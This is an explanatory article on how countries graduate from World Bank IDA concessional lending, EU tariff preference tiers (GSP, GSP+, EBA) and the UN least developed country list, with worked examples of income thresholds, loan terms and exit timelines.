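# Graduation from Development Finance and Trade Preferences, and Its Lessons for Exits from AI Treaty Tiers

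## What is graduation from favoured treatment?

Bangladesh has been on the United Nations list of least developed countries since 1975 and was due to leave it on 24 November 2026. Less than a month before that date, the UN General Assembly postponed its exit to 24 November 2029 (Xinhua, *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation*, 2026). While Bangladesh stays on the list, its exporters can sell to Europe without duties or quotas. They cannot expect the same terms afterwards, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026).

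Graduation is the rule-governed loss of a favourable status because a country no longer needs it. Although the word suggests an honour, a graduating country loses cheap loans, low tariffs abroad, or a claim to special help. Favourable treatment can also end for reasons unrelated to need, and such exits are not graduation. The law behind a tariff preference may expire, or the country may sign a trade agreement that gives it terms at least as good. Under the European Union's *Applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026), the regulation that renews the EU's preferences, the standard preferences stop two years after such an agreement takes effect, however poor the partner is.

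Designers of AI agreements might study this record because a treaty that treats states unequally needs a rule for when the unequal treatment ends. Lenders, importers and the UN have applied such rules for decades, often to states that preferred to keep their favoured treatment.

### Three systems of favoured treatment

The International Development Association (IDA) is the arm of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries. The Bank's original arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), dates from 1944 and lends to governments that the Bank judges able to repay. According to the World Bank's *History*, IDA followed on 24 September 1960 to offer less developed countries more flexible terms than IBRD could. Its loans, which the World Bank (2024) calls credits, carry little or no interest, and donor governments refill the fund in rounds known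 as replenishments. The Bank decides who may borrow, within limits set by IDA's founding articles. The World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review* (2023) explains that these articles reserve the money for less developed areas and forbid IDA to lend where a country could get the finance from IBRD, or from private lenders on reasonable terms. The idea of exit was therefore there from the start. By November 2024, thirty-five countries had graduated, according to the World Bank's *International Development Association (IDA)* (2024).

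Tariff preferences come from individual importers. Under the Generalised System of Preferences (GSP), a rich importer charges developing countries lower tariffs than it charges other suppliers of the same goods, without asking for matching cuts. The European Union has run such a scheme since 1971 and divides it into three tiers, of which standard GSP is the basic one. GSP+ gives zero tariffs on many products to economically vulnerable countries that ratify and carry out listed conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance. Everything But Arms (EBA) gives the least developed countries duty-free and quota-free access for all goods except arms. Under the 2026 regulation, standard GSP and GSP+ run for ten years, while EBA has no expiry date.

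The third system is the UN category of least developed country (LDC). The General Assembly created it on 18 November 1971, in a resolution called *Identification of the least developed among the developing countries* (1971), by 106 votes, with 25 of the 131 members not voting. The United Nations' *The UN Least Developed Country category* says the purpose was to attract special international support for the organisation's most vulnerable and disadvantaged members. Traeger, in *Least developed countries at 50*, traces the idea to research at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and to later work by the Committee for Development Planning. In the UN General Assembly's committee debate of 1971, delegates had a first list of 25 countries to consider. The planning committee's successor, the Committee for Development Policy (CDP), now assesses countries on income, human assets (health and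 education) and vulnerability to shocks, but it can only recommend which countries should join or leave. The Economic and Social Council and the General Assembly adopt the resolutions that decide this. The United Nations' *Least Developed Countries* lists those resolutions by country.

LDC status brings little money by itself, but others attach benefits to it, and these make up most of its value. The clearest example is EBA, for which the EU uses the UN's LDC list to decide who qualifies. For standard GSP, the EU uses the World Bank's income groups instead. A decision by the UN or the World Bank can therefore end a benefit that the EU provides. Countries also move through these systems at different speeds. In late 2023 the UN still classed Bangladesh as an LDC, while the World Bank already classed it as a gap country, meaning one above IDA's income cut-off but not yet creditworthy enough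 for IBRD loans.

### How the World Bank measures income

All three systems use some version of the same number, gross national income (GNI) per capita. GNI is everything that a country's residents earn, at home and abroad; dividing it by the population gives an average income. (Gross domestic product, the more familiar figure, counts income generated inside the country's borders.)

To compare countries the Bank has to turn local currency into dollars, and market exchange rates are a poor tool for that. A currency can lose a fifth of its value in a year without its owners becoming a fifth poorer. The Bank therefore uses the Atlas method, which averages exchange rates over three years and corrects the two older ones for inflation:

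Atlas rate for year *t* = ⅓ × [ *e*(*t*−2) × *r*(*t*−2) + *e*(*t*−1) × *r*(*t*−1) + *e*(*t*) ]

Here *e* is a year's average exchange rate, in local currency per dollar, and *r* is the rise in the country's prices from that year to year *t*, divided by the rise in international prices over the same period.

In a World Bank example, a currency falls from 3 to the dollar to 4 and then to 5. Over those two years local prices rise by 50 per cent and international prices by 10 per cent, so the method multiplies the oldest rate by 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36, and gets 4.09. The same step turns the middle rate of 4 into 4.58. Averaging these with the current rate of 5 gives 4.56. If the country's GNI is 150 billion in local currency and its population is 15 million, the result is $2,194 a head. The current market rate alone would have given $2,000. A plain three-year average would have given $2,500,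 which overstates income because it values today's inflated incomes partly at exchange rates from before the inflation. A threshold at $2,100 or $2,300 would therefore classify the same economy differently depending on the method.

Each 1 July the Bank uses these figures to place countries in four income groups, and it keeps them there for a year even if better data become available. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) reproduces the Bank's current thresholds, and the World Bank's *FY26 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* (2025) gives those for the two previous years.

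| Income group (GNI per capita) | From July 2024 | From July 2025 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | up to $1,145 | up to $1,135 | up to $1,175 |
| Lower-middle | $1,146–$4,515 | $1,136–$4,495 | $1,176–$4,635 |
| Upper-middle | $4,516–$14,005 | $4,496–$13,935 | $4,636–$14,375 |
| High | above $14,005 | above $13,935 | above $14,375 |

Each year the Bank adjusts the thresholds to try to hold them constant in real terms, using a weighted average of price changes in China, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the euro area. Exchange rates against the dollar also affect that average, which is why the thresholds could fall in 2025 without a general fall in prices.

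Countries cross the income thresholds for different reasons. Six moved up in July 2026 and none moved down, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Viet Nam moved up because of an export boom. Jordan moved up because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found that the economy was nearly 10 per cent larger than they had thought. In Togo the deciding factor was a census that cut the population estimate by 11.7 per cent, which raised estimated income per head. Togo's economy also grew by 5.9 per cent in 2025, but the Bank does not attribute the move to growth.

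According to Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?*, when the Bank introduced the income groups in the late 1980s, it used its existing limit for concessional loans as the boundary between low and middle income. It chose the other two thresholds from the spread of country incomes at the time. The income groups and the lending rules have since diverged. The Bank keeps separate lending categories (IDA, IBRD, and "blend" for countries that may borrow from both) and can change a country's category at any time of year. It describes the income groups as a tool for analysis but acknowledges that outside organisations use them for operational and regulatory decisions. For example, the groups have legal consequences under the EU's tariff scheme.

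### The Enabling Clause

World trade law starts from equal treatment. Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty on which the World Trade Organization (WTO) later built, requires a member that lowers a tariff for one trading partner to lower it for all members. A tariff cut for poor countries alone breaks that rule, but GATT's members approved such cuts in a June 1971 decision. On 28 November 1979 they adopted a broader text, *Differential and More Favourable Treatment Reciprocity and Fuller Participation of Developing Countries* (1979), known as the Enabling Clause.

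The Enabling Clause's first paragraph lets members treat developing countries more favourably "notwithstanding" Article I. The second lists what this covers, including GSP tariffs and special treatment for the least developed countries. Offering preferences is optional, because the clause uses the word "may", but an importer that offers them has to meet some conditions. The preferences must not create undue difficulties for other members' trade or stand in the way of general tariff cuts. Under paragraph 3(c), the importer must also design them, and if necessary modify them, to respond to the "development, financial and trade needs" of developing countries.

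In paragraph 7, developing countries "expect" that their capacity to make concessions will improve as their economies develop, and that they will then "participate more fully" in GATT's rights and obligations. This goes further than paragraph 3(c), under which a country could lose a tariff discount because its needs have changed and still owe its partners nothing new. Under paragraph 7, the country also expects to take on duties of its own, such as cutting its tariffs in negotiations.

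The clause does not set out how this should happen. It sets no income level or date at which fuller participation begins, and it gives no body the job of deciding when a country has reached that point. It also does not define a developing country. In the preamble to its 2026 regulation, the European Union concludes that, since the WTO has no definition, the countries that grant preferences choose who receives them.

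### Should favoured treatment end?

The simplest reason for exit is scarcity, which applies most directly to IDA because it has a limited sum to lend in each replenishment. The World Bank says that relatively richer borrowers should leave in a timely manner to free resources for poorer ones. But of the 75 countries eligible in November 2023, fewer than half met both of IDA's tests, low income and a lack of creditworthiness. The others qualified under the Bank's provisions for gap and blend countries or its exception for small island economies. One of the 75, the new oil producer Guyana, had just become a high-income country.

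Tariff preferences do not run out in the same way, but a country's preference is worth less when stronger competitors have one too. A garment maker in a very poor country gains little from duty-free entry to the EU if a better-equipped rival in a middle-income country also enters duty-free. The EU excludes upper-middle-income and high-income countries from standard GSP on the ground that including them would add to the competitive pressure on poorer exporters.

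Fairness is also a reason for graduation, and would be even if nothing were scarce. Unequal treatment needs a justification, and in all three systems that justification is need. A country that keeps its status after the need has gone has an unjustified advantage over others in a similar position. The EU makes this argument in legal terms, describing the exclusion of richer countries as a way to prevent unjustified discrimination.

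Graduating countries can object, however, that exit penalises success. A government that has raised incomes, often with the help of a benefit, then loses that benefit, so the threshold works somewhat like a tax on growth. Bangladeshi businesses had asked for more time for this reason, with the garment and pharmaceutical industries in mind, bdnews24.com reported. The World Bank and the EU partly accept the objection. The World Bank recognises that countries may still be vulnerable after they pass the income cut-off, so it refuses to set a mechanical timetable for leaving IDA. The EU has eased the entry conditions for GSP+ so that more former LDCs can join. Still, the objection seems to bear more on when and how abruptly a country should leave than on whether it should leave at all, since taken to its limit it would keep Guyana in IDA permanently.

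The complaint that donors alone set the terms is harder to answer, at least for tariffs. The importer decides which countries count as developing, where the income line falls and when to move it. Its motives are also mixed, as the EU's stated objectives for GSP include fighting poverty "while averting harm to Union industry's interests". The imbalance is milder in IDA, but the Bank wrote its 2023 review of the graduation rules at the request of the IDA Deputies, who represent donor governments. The complaint is weakest for the LDC list, because the General Assembly makes the final decision and the listed countries can vote there.

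Trade preferences are gifts, and a published graduation rule protects recipients better than leaving the decision entirely to the donor. But under the Enabling Clause, an importer that modifies or withdraws a preference only has to notify other WTO members and consult them if they ask, and recipients cannot veto the change.

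## How does a country leave the World Bank's concessional lending?

IDA has a clear rule for when a country starts to graduate and no fixed rule for when it finishes. The process starts once GNI per capita has passed the operational cut-off, which is $1,365 for the year that began in July 2026. The country then moves through one or two intermediate categories before it borrows only from IBRD, and some countries have spent decades in between. (The Bank names its fiscal years after the calendar year in which they end, so FY24 ran from July 2023 to June 2024.)

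### From IDA-only to IBRD-only

The poorest borrowers are IDA-only countries. Typically, their income is below the cut-off and the World Bank does not consider them creditworthy enough for IBRD loans. The Bank defines creditworthiness as the ability to service new foreign debt at market interest rates over the longer term.

When a country's income has been above the cut-off for more than two years but the country is still not creditworthy, the Bank moves it to the gap category. The Bank bases this move on income figures it calculates itself, and the government does not have to apply for it. Because of the two-year wait, a single unusually good year does not trigger the move.

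To move to blend status and borrow from IBRD as well, a country needs a positive creditworthiness assessment. IBRD carries one out only if the government requests it. Bank staff then examine political risk, foreign debt, public finances, the balance of payments, growth prospects, monetary policy, the financial sector and company debt. According to *A Better Outcome for the Poorest*, by Mathiasen, Landers and Martinez (2026) of the Center for Global Development, a gap country has no deadline for requesting an assessment, and the Bank keeps its assessment process private. Other lenders can classify the same country differently. In 2023, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank already treated Bangladesh as a blend country, while the World Bank classed it as a gap country.

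The last step, to IBRD-only, is decided country by country. The Bank's management reviews a country's circumstances and recommends whether it should graduate. According to Mathiasen and colleagues, the IDA Deputies, who represent donor governments, then decide. Borrowing countries also send representatives to the Deputies' meetings. The World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review and Launch of the IDA21 Replenishment Meetings* reports that at a meeting in Zanzibar in December 2023, the Deputies and the borrowers' representatives supported management's advice to graduate no country at the end of IDA20, the funding round that ran to mid-2025. Exits normally take effect at the end of a round. Past graduates had spent about two rounds, or roughly six years, as blend countries.

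Countries do not always follow this order. A creditworthy country with strong exports, large reserves and a record of borrowing on international markets can graduate before its income reaches the cut-off. Equatorial Guinea left quickly, in FY99, after discovering oil. Countries also move backwards. Zambia was a gap country until FY24 and is now IDA-only again.

### Why the cut-off does not end eligibility

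IDA's two tests are low income and a lack of creditworthiness. A gap country has risen above the income cut-off but is still not creditworthy enough to borrow from IBRD, and private lenders may charge more than it can afford. If IDA stopped lending at the cut-off, such a country could lose its only cheap source of foreign finance after a slight rise in income. The Bank therefore keeps lending, but it regards the access as temporary and expects the government to become creditworthy as fast as it can.

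Blend countries remain eligible for concessional lending even though they have some access to IBRD. The Bank says this is because their creditworthiness is limited. In 2023 every blend country with a credit rating was below investment grade. Of the ten that the Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had assessed under their debt framework for low-income countries, seven were in debt distress or at high risk of it.

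The Bank also considers factors outside both tests. Its statistical model of graduation includes poverty, population, exports, life expectancy, urbanisation, fragility, the quality of institutions and income from natural resources. For Nigeria and Pakistan, the Bank pointed to state and provincial governments that run many public services but would struggle to borrow from IBRD. Uzbekistan was the only one of the ten at low risk of debt distress, but the Bank still judged it unready to leave IDA, citing weak institutions, a poverty rate of 25 per cent and the cost of completing its move to a market economy.

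### How loan terms harden

Mathiasen and colleagues set out the terms that applied in April 2026. They calculate the grant element of each type of finance, the share of the money that amounts to a gift, by discounting future repayments at 5 per cent a year. A $100 loan with a grant element of 30 per cent has repayments worth $70 today.

| Type of finance | Interest | Years to repay | Years before principal falls due | Grant element |
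|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA grant | none | none | none | 100% |
| IDA 40-year credit | 0% | 40 | 11 | 69% |
| IDA small-economy credit | 1.25% | 40 | 10 | 51% |
| IDA regular credit | 1.28% | 31 | 6 | 43% |
| IDA credit on blend terms (fixed rate) | 2.11% | 25 | 5 | 30% |
| IBRD loan for blend countries and recent graduates | benchmark rate + 0.73–1.43% | 5–20 | varies | 3.5–6% |

IDA-only countries receive grants or the softer credits, depending partly on their risk of debt distress. Gap and blend countries both borrow on blend terms, so a country's IDA loans become more expensive when it enters the gap category, before IBRD has judged it creditworthy.

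Leaving IDA altogether is a bigger change than moving from regular to blend terms. The move to blend terms reduces the grant element of a country's loans by 13 percentage points, and the move to IBRD reduces it by at least 24 more. The interest rate on IBRD loans also varies with the market. With the benchmark at its five-year average of 3.31 per cent, a recent graduate would pay between 4.0 and 4.7 per cent, about twice the fixed rate on blend terms.

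In principle, the blend stage spreads this change over several years, because a country can take a growing share of its loans from IBRD. The larger blend countries have mostly not done so. From FY20 to FY25, IDA committed an average of $7.5 billion a year to them, while IBRD committed only $1.7 billion. Nigeria received no IBRD commitments in three of those six years.

### Accelerated repayment

Graduation can also raise the cost of loans a country took out while it was poor. Since 1987 IDA has included an accelerated repayment clause in its credit agreements, reasoning that countries can repay faster as they develop. The current version, from 1996, covers borrowers that have been above the cut-off for three years in a row and are creditworthy for IBRD. They must repay principal at twice the original rate once a credit is more than five years old.

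Suppose a country that has graduated owes $100 million on an interest-free credit and is due to repay $10 million a year for ten years. Under the clause, it pays $20 million a year for five years. The total is the same, but the country loses the use of the money sooner. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the original payments are worth $77.2 million today and the doubled ones $86.6 million, so acceleration costs the country about $9.4 million.

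The government may ask to pay interest in place of some or all of the extra principal, as long as the present value stays the same. In this example it would keep the ten-year schedule and pay about 2.1 per cent interest on the outstanding balance. Its payments would fall each year, from $12.1 million in the first to $10.2 million in the last. (The 5 per cent discount rate is illustrative, and a different rate would change the interest charge.) This option suits a government that is short of cash in the years just after it graduates.

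IDA first used the clause during its sixteenth funding round, and by November 2023 had applied it to eighteen countries. It later cancelled the acceleration for Sri Lanka, which had returned to IDA. The World Bank has never applied the clause to a country that had not yet graduated, so a blend country keeps its access to IDA credits and its old repayment schedule until it graduates. This gives governments a financial reason to wait, and a gap country can do so because it decides when to request the assessment that moves it towards graduation. It would be hard, however, to prove that any particular government has waited for that reason.

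### The small-economy exception

The Bank has never applied the income cut-off to most small islands in the usual way. In 1985 its board let six of them keep their access to IDA although their incomes were above the cut-off or close to it: Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines, and Tonga. The Bank judged most of them too weak to borrow from IBRD, so enforcing the cut-off strictly would have left them without either lender. The board also considered their small markets, their distance from trading partners, the high cost of basic infrastructure and their exposure to economic shocks. Vulnerability to disasters and climate change became a formal condition for some entrants only in 2019.

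An island with the exception skips the gap category. If it is not creditworthy, the Bank keeps it IDA-only, which leaves it eligible for grants, and it receives credits on the small-economy terms in the table above. Twelve more countries have received the exception since 1985. Of all eighteen, only St Kitts and Nevis has graduated, in FY94.

Several mainland countries with small populations objected that they were poorer than some of the islands and faced similar risks. Belize and Suriname formally asked for access. At the Zanzibar meeting, donors and borrowers agreed to extend the exception to qualifying non-island small states (those with up to 1.5 million people). The Bank expected Belize, Eswatini and Suriname to qualify because all three had moderate incomes, high vulnerability and weak credit ratings. Mathiasen and colleagues report that all three have since gained access. Bhutan and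 Djibouti, already in IDA as gap countries, stood to become eligible for grants.

The Bank's management had also proposed to make borrowing more expensive for the richest small states. When the seventeen islands then in the scheme first received the exception, their incomes were on average 74 per cent above the cut-off. By FY24 they were 345 per cent above it. A rule from 2019 already allowed the Bank to harden an island's terms, but only after three years above the high-income threshold, and it had not yet affected any country. Management wanted to use a lower threshold, the income level at which IBRD starts to discuss a country's graduation from its own loans. Some participants objected that many islands were already at high risk of debt distress. The meeting approved the proposal to let more countries in, but the World Bank left the terms as they were and moved the question to the negotiations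 for the next round.

### The eroding cut-off

The Bank raises the cut-off over time, but world income has risen much faster. When the Bank introduced the cut-off in FY89, it was $580, or 17.4 per cent of world GNI per capita. By FY24 it was $1,315, or 10.3 per cent. Those percentages imply that world GNI per capita rose from about $3,300 to about $12,800. The World Bank calculates that the FY24 cut-off would have been $2,225 if it had kept its original share.

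The difference changes which countries count as having overstayed. In FY24 IDA had seven active blend countries that were not small states, and all seven were above the actual cut-off. Six of them (Cameroon, the Republic of Congo, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uzbekistan) had incomes below $2,225, so by the 1989 standard only Papua New Guinea had grown too rich for IDA.

One remedy would be to raise the cut-off. A paper published by the Brookings Institution (2015) argued for raising it sharply, prompted by India's approaching exit, which it called a case of "defining development down". The Bank has repeatedly decided against this, arguing that a higher cut-off would barely change the demand for IDA money and might harm IDA's finances. The first claim is plausible because countries above the cut-off can borrow anyway. The second probably reflects the fact that a higher cut-off would let more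 countries borrow at the softest rates. The Bank prefers to keep the number and apply it flexibly. Some participants in Zanzibar were uneasy with this and asked whether the cut-off needed more thought, given that 60 per cent of IDA countries were above it.

### Firm rules or separate judgements?

By July 2026 IDA had 78 eligible countries, eight more than in 2020. Mathiasen and colleagues count 47 of them above the FY26 cut-off of $1,325 per person. Ten of the 13 gap countries had been above that level since before 2020. Honduras was last below it in 2005, and Kosovo, with an income of $6,910 per person, has never been below it. Mathiasen and colleagues apply the FY26 cut-off to every year, although earlier cut-offs were lower ($1,185 in FY17, for instance). Some countries will therefore have crossed the cut-off in force at the time even earlier than the count suggests.

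However, 23 of the 47 are small economies, most of which are in the group because of a deliberate exception. Nigeria has since left the group because its latest income figure is below the FY27 cut-off. The long-standing gap countries are stronger evidence that exit is slow.

The main complaint is that richer borrowers crowd out poorer ones. Between FY20 and FY25, gap and blend countries received 42 per cent of IDA's commitments, and IDA-only countries received 54 per cent. IDA-only countries have fewer alternatives to IDA, which by FY24 supplied more than 30 per cent of their external finance, against 13 per cent for blend countries. Donor money is also tight, and the US administration has asked Congress to cut the country's yearly IDA contribution from $1.07 billion to $867 million.

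They also found little planning for exit. Of the Bank's strategies for current blend countries, only Pakistan's mentions IDA graduation, which it predicts will not happen before mid-2035. The Bank's records list Pakistan as a blend country since before FY00, so by mid-2035 it will have held a supposedly temporary status for at least 35 years.

Mathiasen and colleagues propose three tests for exit:

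- income at least double the cut-off over two funding rounds
- a low or moderate risk of debt distress
- access to private capital markets, as the IMF defines it

Under the proposed model, a country that meets all three tests would graduate to IBRD, as Kosovo and Uzbekistan currently would. High-income countries would also leave IDA, though so far only Guyana qualifies. A country that meets two tests, such as Bangladesh, Benin or Honduras, would also move to IBRD but could take part of its loans at a new intermediate rate. The suggested terms are 3 per cent interest over 20 years, with a grant element of about 19 per cent. IBRD would cover the cost, roughly $1 billion a year, from its profits. Countries that meet one test would stay in IDA and borrow more from IBRD.

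The income test in this model is milder than the accompanying criticism of lax graduation might suggest. Double the FY26 cut-off is $2,650, which is higher than the $2,225 that would have restored the 1989 standard in FY24. So the proposal partly corrects for the erosion, and the two camps are closer on income than they first appear. They disagree more about whether a country that meets the tests should have to leave.

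The World Bank defends its case-by-case approach by arguing that economic and political progress in many IDA countries is volatile and fragile. Recent events partly support this. Average income in blend countries fell by 7.8 per cent in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and in Cabo Verde by 19.4 per cent before recovering. Sri Lanka graduated in FY17 and was back in IDA by December 2022. A country that leaves too early may have to borrow at market rates just before a crisis, when it can least afford to.

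Creditworthiness is the most disputed part of the reform case. Mathiasen and colleagues argue that IBRD is too cautious. They cite forty years of data from development banks, in which governments defaulted on an average of 0.77 per cent of loans and the banks recovered about 95 per cent of what they were owed. They also note that seven gap countries have issued international bonds since 2020, including five issues by Benin. But they call bond issues a crude proxy, and four of the seven countries (Ghana, Laos, Senegal and Sri Lanka) are rated CCC+, well below investment grade. The default data are also limited, because they mostly describe countries that borrowed under the existing cautious rules.

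The reform would also have costs for IDA and IBRD. Blend countries supply about a third of the repayments that IDA recycles into new loans, and the paper predicts that this income would shrink after two funding rounds if those countries left. IBRD would take on weaker borrowers and might have to set more money aside against losses. The paper argues that IBRD could do so without losing its top credit rating, since it could lend about $100 billion more before reaching its minimum ratio of equity to loans.

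The Bank's argument for flexibility is persuasive for the final decision to graduate a country, but it does not justify letting a gap country choose when its creditworthiness is assessed. IBRD could assess every gap country on a fixed schedule and still turn down those that were not ready. The Center for Global Development has suggested another modest change, that IDA track each country's efforts to graduate and report on them at every mid-term review. Neither step would force any country out, but donors would know which countries had stayed because they were too weak to graduate and which had stayed because they had not been assessed.

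Discretion also leaves room for bargaining. According to Global Policy's *The Donors' Dilemma*, India, then IDA's largest borrower, would have graduated at the end of 2013 under the usual rules. The Deputies instead accepted a proposal for further support from 2014 to 2017, in smaller amounts and on harder terms. This may well have been sensible, given how many poor people lived in India, but a smaller country could not count on the same attention.

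### The 2026 review and Guyana

The dispute was still unresolved when donors met in Tashkent in December 2026 for the mid-term review of IDA21, the current round. A few weeks earlier, Kenny had described "considerable slippage" in graduating countries above the income threshold and called for the next round to enforce the rules more tightly (*Improve IDA Impact*, 2026). In Tashkent, donors also began talks on that round, IDA22, which will run from July 2028 to June 2031. Anna Bjerde, the Bank's managing director of operations, said in an interview that she hoped to match the current round's record of $100 billion, although many donors' budgets were tight (Geo News, *World Bank aims to match record $100bn funding round for poorest nations*, 2026).

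Early news reports from Tashkent mention no decision on the graduation rules or on any country's exit. Uzbekistan, the host, announced that it plans to become an IDA donor from 2028, after borrowing $7.9 billion from the fund, according to Haberler's *Özbekistan 2028'den itibaren Dünya Bankası IDA'sına donör olmayı planlıyor* (2026). It is one of the two countries that pass all three proposed exit tests, and its plan to donate makes its continued borrowing harder to defend.

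Guyana, whose income has risen sharply with its oil exports, is the country closest to having a scheduled exit. In 2023 donors and borrowers agreed to assess its readiness at the end of IDA21, in mid-2028. Its government would first have to request a creditworthiness assessment. The World Bank's *Guyana* page, with project figures to May 2026, still lists the country as eligible for IDA lending only. In October 2025, more than two years after the Bank first classed it as high-income, Guyana signed a new $156 million IDA financing agreement for roads, NCN Guyana reported.

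## How does a country lose its tariff preferences?

The European Union withdraws tariff preferences from a country outside the LDC group after the World Bank has classed it as upper-middle-income or higher for three years in a row. This formula leaves far less room for negotiation than IDA's rules do. The United States left most such decisions to the president until its scheme lapsed at the end of 2020. Under both schemes, a country can also keep its status but lose the preference for an industry or product in which it has become a strong exporter.

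### What the three EU arrangements are worth

The European Union's new rules, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395* (2026), apply from 1 January 2027. According to *The New EU Generalised Scheme of Preferences* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), 65 countries will benefit: 46 under EBA, eight under GSP+ and 11 under standard GSP.

Standard GSP and GSP+ each cover about two-thirds of the EU's product lines. Standard GSP removes the duty on covered goods that the EU calls non-sensitive. On sensitive goods, a label that reflects the situation of European producers, it cuts the normal duty by 3.5 percentage points, or by a fifth for textiles and clothing. GSP+ removes percentage duties on both sensitive and non-sensitive goods within its coverage, and EBA removes duties on everything except arms. The normal duties in this table are illustrative.

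| Product | Normal duty | Standard GSP | GSP+ | EBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive good | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sensitive good | 10% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Garment | 12% | 9.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Good outside standard GSP and GSP+ | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The duty on a country's garments rises by 2.4 percentage points when the country loses standard GSP, and by 12 points when it loses both GSP+ and standard GSP. An income rule that treats the two cases identically therefore costs a country in the second case much more.

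### The three-year income test

Article 4 of the regulation withholds standard GSP from a country that the World Bank has classed as upper-middle-income or high-income for the three consecutive years before the EU updates its list. Article 5 delays the exit until 1 January of the second calendar year after the year in which the country failed that test. For a country that first crossed the line in July 2026 and stayed above it, the dates would be:

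- **July 2026:** first year as upper-middle-income
- **July 2027:** second year
- **July 2028:** third year, so the country fails the test
- **1 January 2029:** deadline for the European Commission, the EU's executive, to complete its yearly review of the list
- **1 January 2030:** preferences end

Exporters would have three and a half years' warning from the first classification and eighteen months from the third. EEAS describes the latter period as a one-year transition, which corresponds to the full calendar year between the review and the exit.

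The World Bank moved Indonesia into the upper-middle-income group in 2020, back down in 2021 and up again in 2023. The first spell did not count towards the three years needed to lose preferences, because those years must be consecutive. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1951* (2025), Indonesia loses standard GSP on 1 January 2027, after upper-middle-income classifications in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Commission decided this under the previous regulation, which had the same three-year test and a slightly different notice rule, but the new rule would have produced the same date.

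Indonesia may not face higher duties for long, if at all. When the Commission proposed the removal in September 2025, the EU and Indonesia expected their free trade agreement to take effect on the day the preferences ended, according to the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. That depended on timely ratification.

When a trade agreement ends a country's standard GSP preferences, the agreement and the preferences overlap for between two and three years. The preferences stop on 1 January of the third calendar year after the agreement takes effect, so an agreement that took effect at any point in 2027 would end them on 1 January 2030.

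Least developed countries are exempt from both rules. They keep EBA regardless of their income or the agreements they sign. A country that leaves the UN list keeps EBA for another three years.

### Countries already above the line

In July 2026 the World Bank moved five countries into the upper-middle-income group: Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Viet Nam. All five were lower-middle-income on its July 2025 list, so 2026 is the first year of the count. Jordan and Viet Nam receive no EU preferences under the scheme. Micronesia receives standard GSP, and the Philippines and Sri Lanka receive GSP+.

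If the Philippines and Sri Lanka stay above the income threshold in 2027 and 2028, they will lose their preferences on 1 January 2030. The Philippines' GNI per capita was $4,850 in 2025, Việt Nam News reported, which is less than 5 per cent above the $4,636 threshold. Sri Lanka, still recovering from its 2022 economic collapse, crossed the threshold narrowly, according to a summary of the World Bank's analysis. A weaker currency could push either country back below it and restart the count.

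Both governments also have to decide whether to reapply for GSP+. The European Union will treat the eight current GSP+ countries as members until 31 December 2028. Any that want to stay must apply by then, with a plan for carrying out 32 international conventions. The regulation lists these countries as standard GSP beneficiaries with an added status, and EEAS applies the income exit to every country that is not an LDC. GSP+ would therefore end at the same time as standard GSP. For a country that stays above the income line, a successful application would add only one year of zero duties, 2029. It would help a country much more if its income fell back below the line, and neither government can be sure whether that will happen.

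Two other GSP+ countries are closer to losing their preferences. One is Cabo Verde, which became an upper-middle-income country in July 2025, as BusinessWorld reported, and kept that status in 2026, when no country moved down. A third upper-middle-income classification in July 2027 would end its preferences on 1 January 2029, the day after its transitional GSP+ status runs out.

Mongolia's exit date is less clear. The World Bank moved it up an income group in July 2024 and has not moved it back, so it has already completed three years. The formula gives an exit date of 1 January 2028, but the transitional article treats Mongolia as a GSP+ country until the end of 2028. The specific provision probably prevails over the general formula, so Mongolian exporters would get one extra year.

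### Product graduation

A country can be poor on average and still have an industry that needs no help. Under Article 8, the EU suspends standard GSP for a group of products from one country when that country supplies too large a share of what the EU buys from all GSP beneficiaries. It uses the average over three years, so that one exceptional year does not decide the matter, and it reviews the list every three years. The European Union sets these thresholds:

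- 17.5 per cent for live plants and flowers, for animal and vegetable oils and fats, and for mineral products
- 37 per cent for textiles and for clothing
- 47 per cent for every other group

The new rules are stricter than the old ones, which set thresholds of 47.2 per cent for textiles and clothing and 57 per cent for most other goods. GSP+ and EBA countries are exempt because the EU considers their exports too narrow and vulnerable for the rule.

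India is the main example. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1909* (2025) suspended preferences from January 2026 for twelve groups of Indian products, including textiles, plastics, chemicals, machinery, and iron and steel. Indian clothing kept its preference because the EU counts it separately from textiles. The regulation also covered four product groups from Indonesia and one from Kenya, live plants and flowers. Kenya's flower growers had little reason to worry because a trade agreement in force since 2024 already gave them duty-free entry.

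The Commission based that list on imports from 2021 to 2023 and on the old thresholds. The list was due to run until the end of 2028, but the new regulation requires a new one from 1 January 2027.

Estimates of the effect on India vary depending on which exports they count. India's commerce ministry put 47 per cent of the country's 2024–25 exports to the EU, worth $35.6 billion, outside the scheme and counted the other $40.2 billion as eligible, according to Outlook Business' *European Union Suspends GSP Export Benefits; India Says No Impact on Shipments*. An Indian official quoted by ECCP, the European chamber of commerce in the Philippines, gave a much smaller eligible total of €12.9 billion for 2023, of which the new list would remove €1.66 billion. The ministry's figure probably includes goods that enter the EU duty-free from any country and so gain nothing from GSP. By the official's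 figures, the decision removed preferences from about 13 per cent of eligible exports.

Product graduation is also reversible. The official noted that leather had regained its preference, and this did not require reopening India's status as a beneficiary.

The rule measures a country's sales only against those of other beneficiaries. Sales by China or Viet Nam do not count, so an industry can lose its preference while holding a small part of the EU market. A country's share can also rise without any growth in its exports. Suppose beneficiaries sell the EU €10 billion of textiles a year and one of them supplies €3.5 billion, or 35 per cent. If another country that sells €1 billion then leaves the scheme, the first country's share rises to 38.9 per cent, above the 37 per cent threshold.

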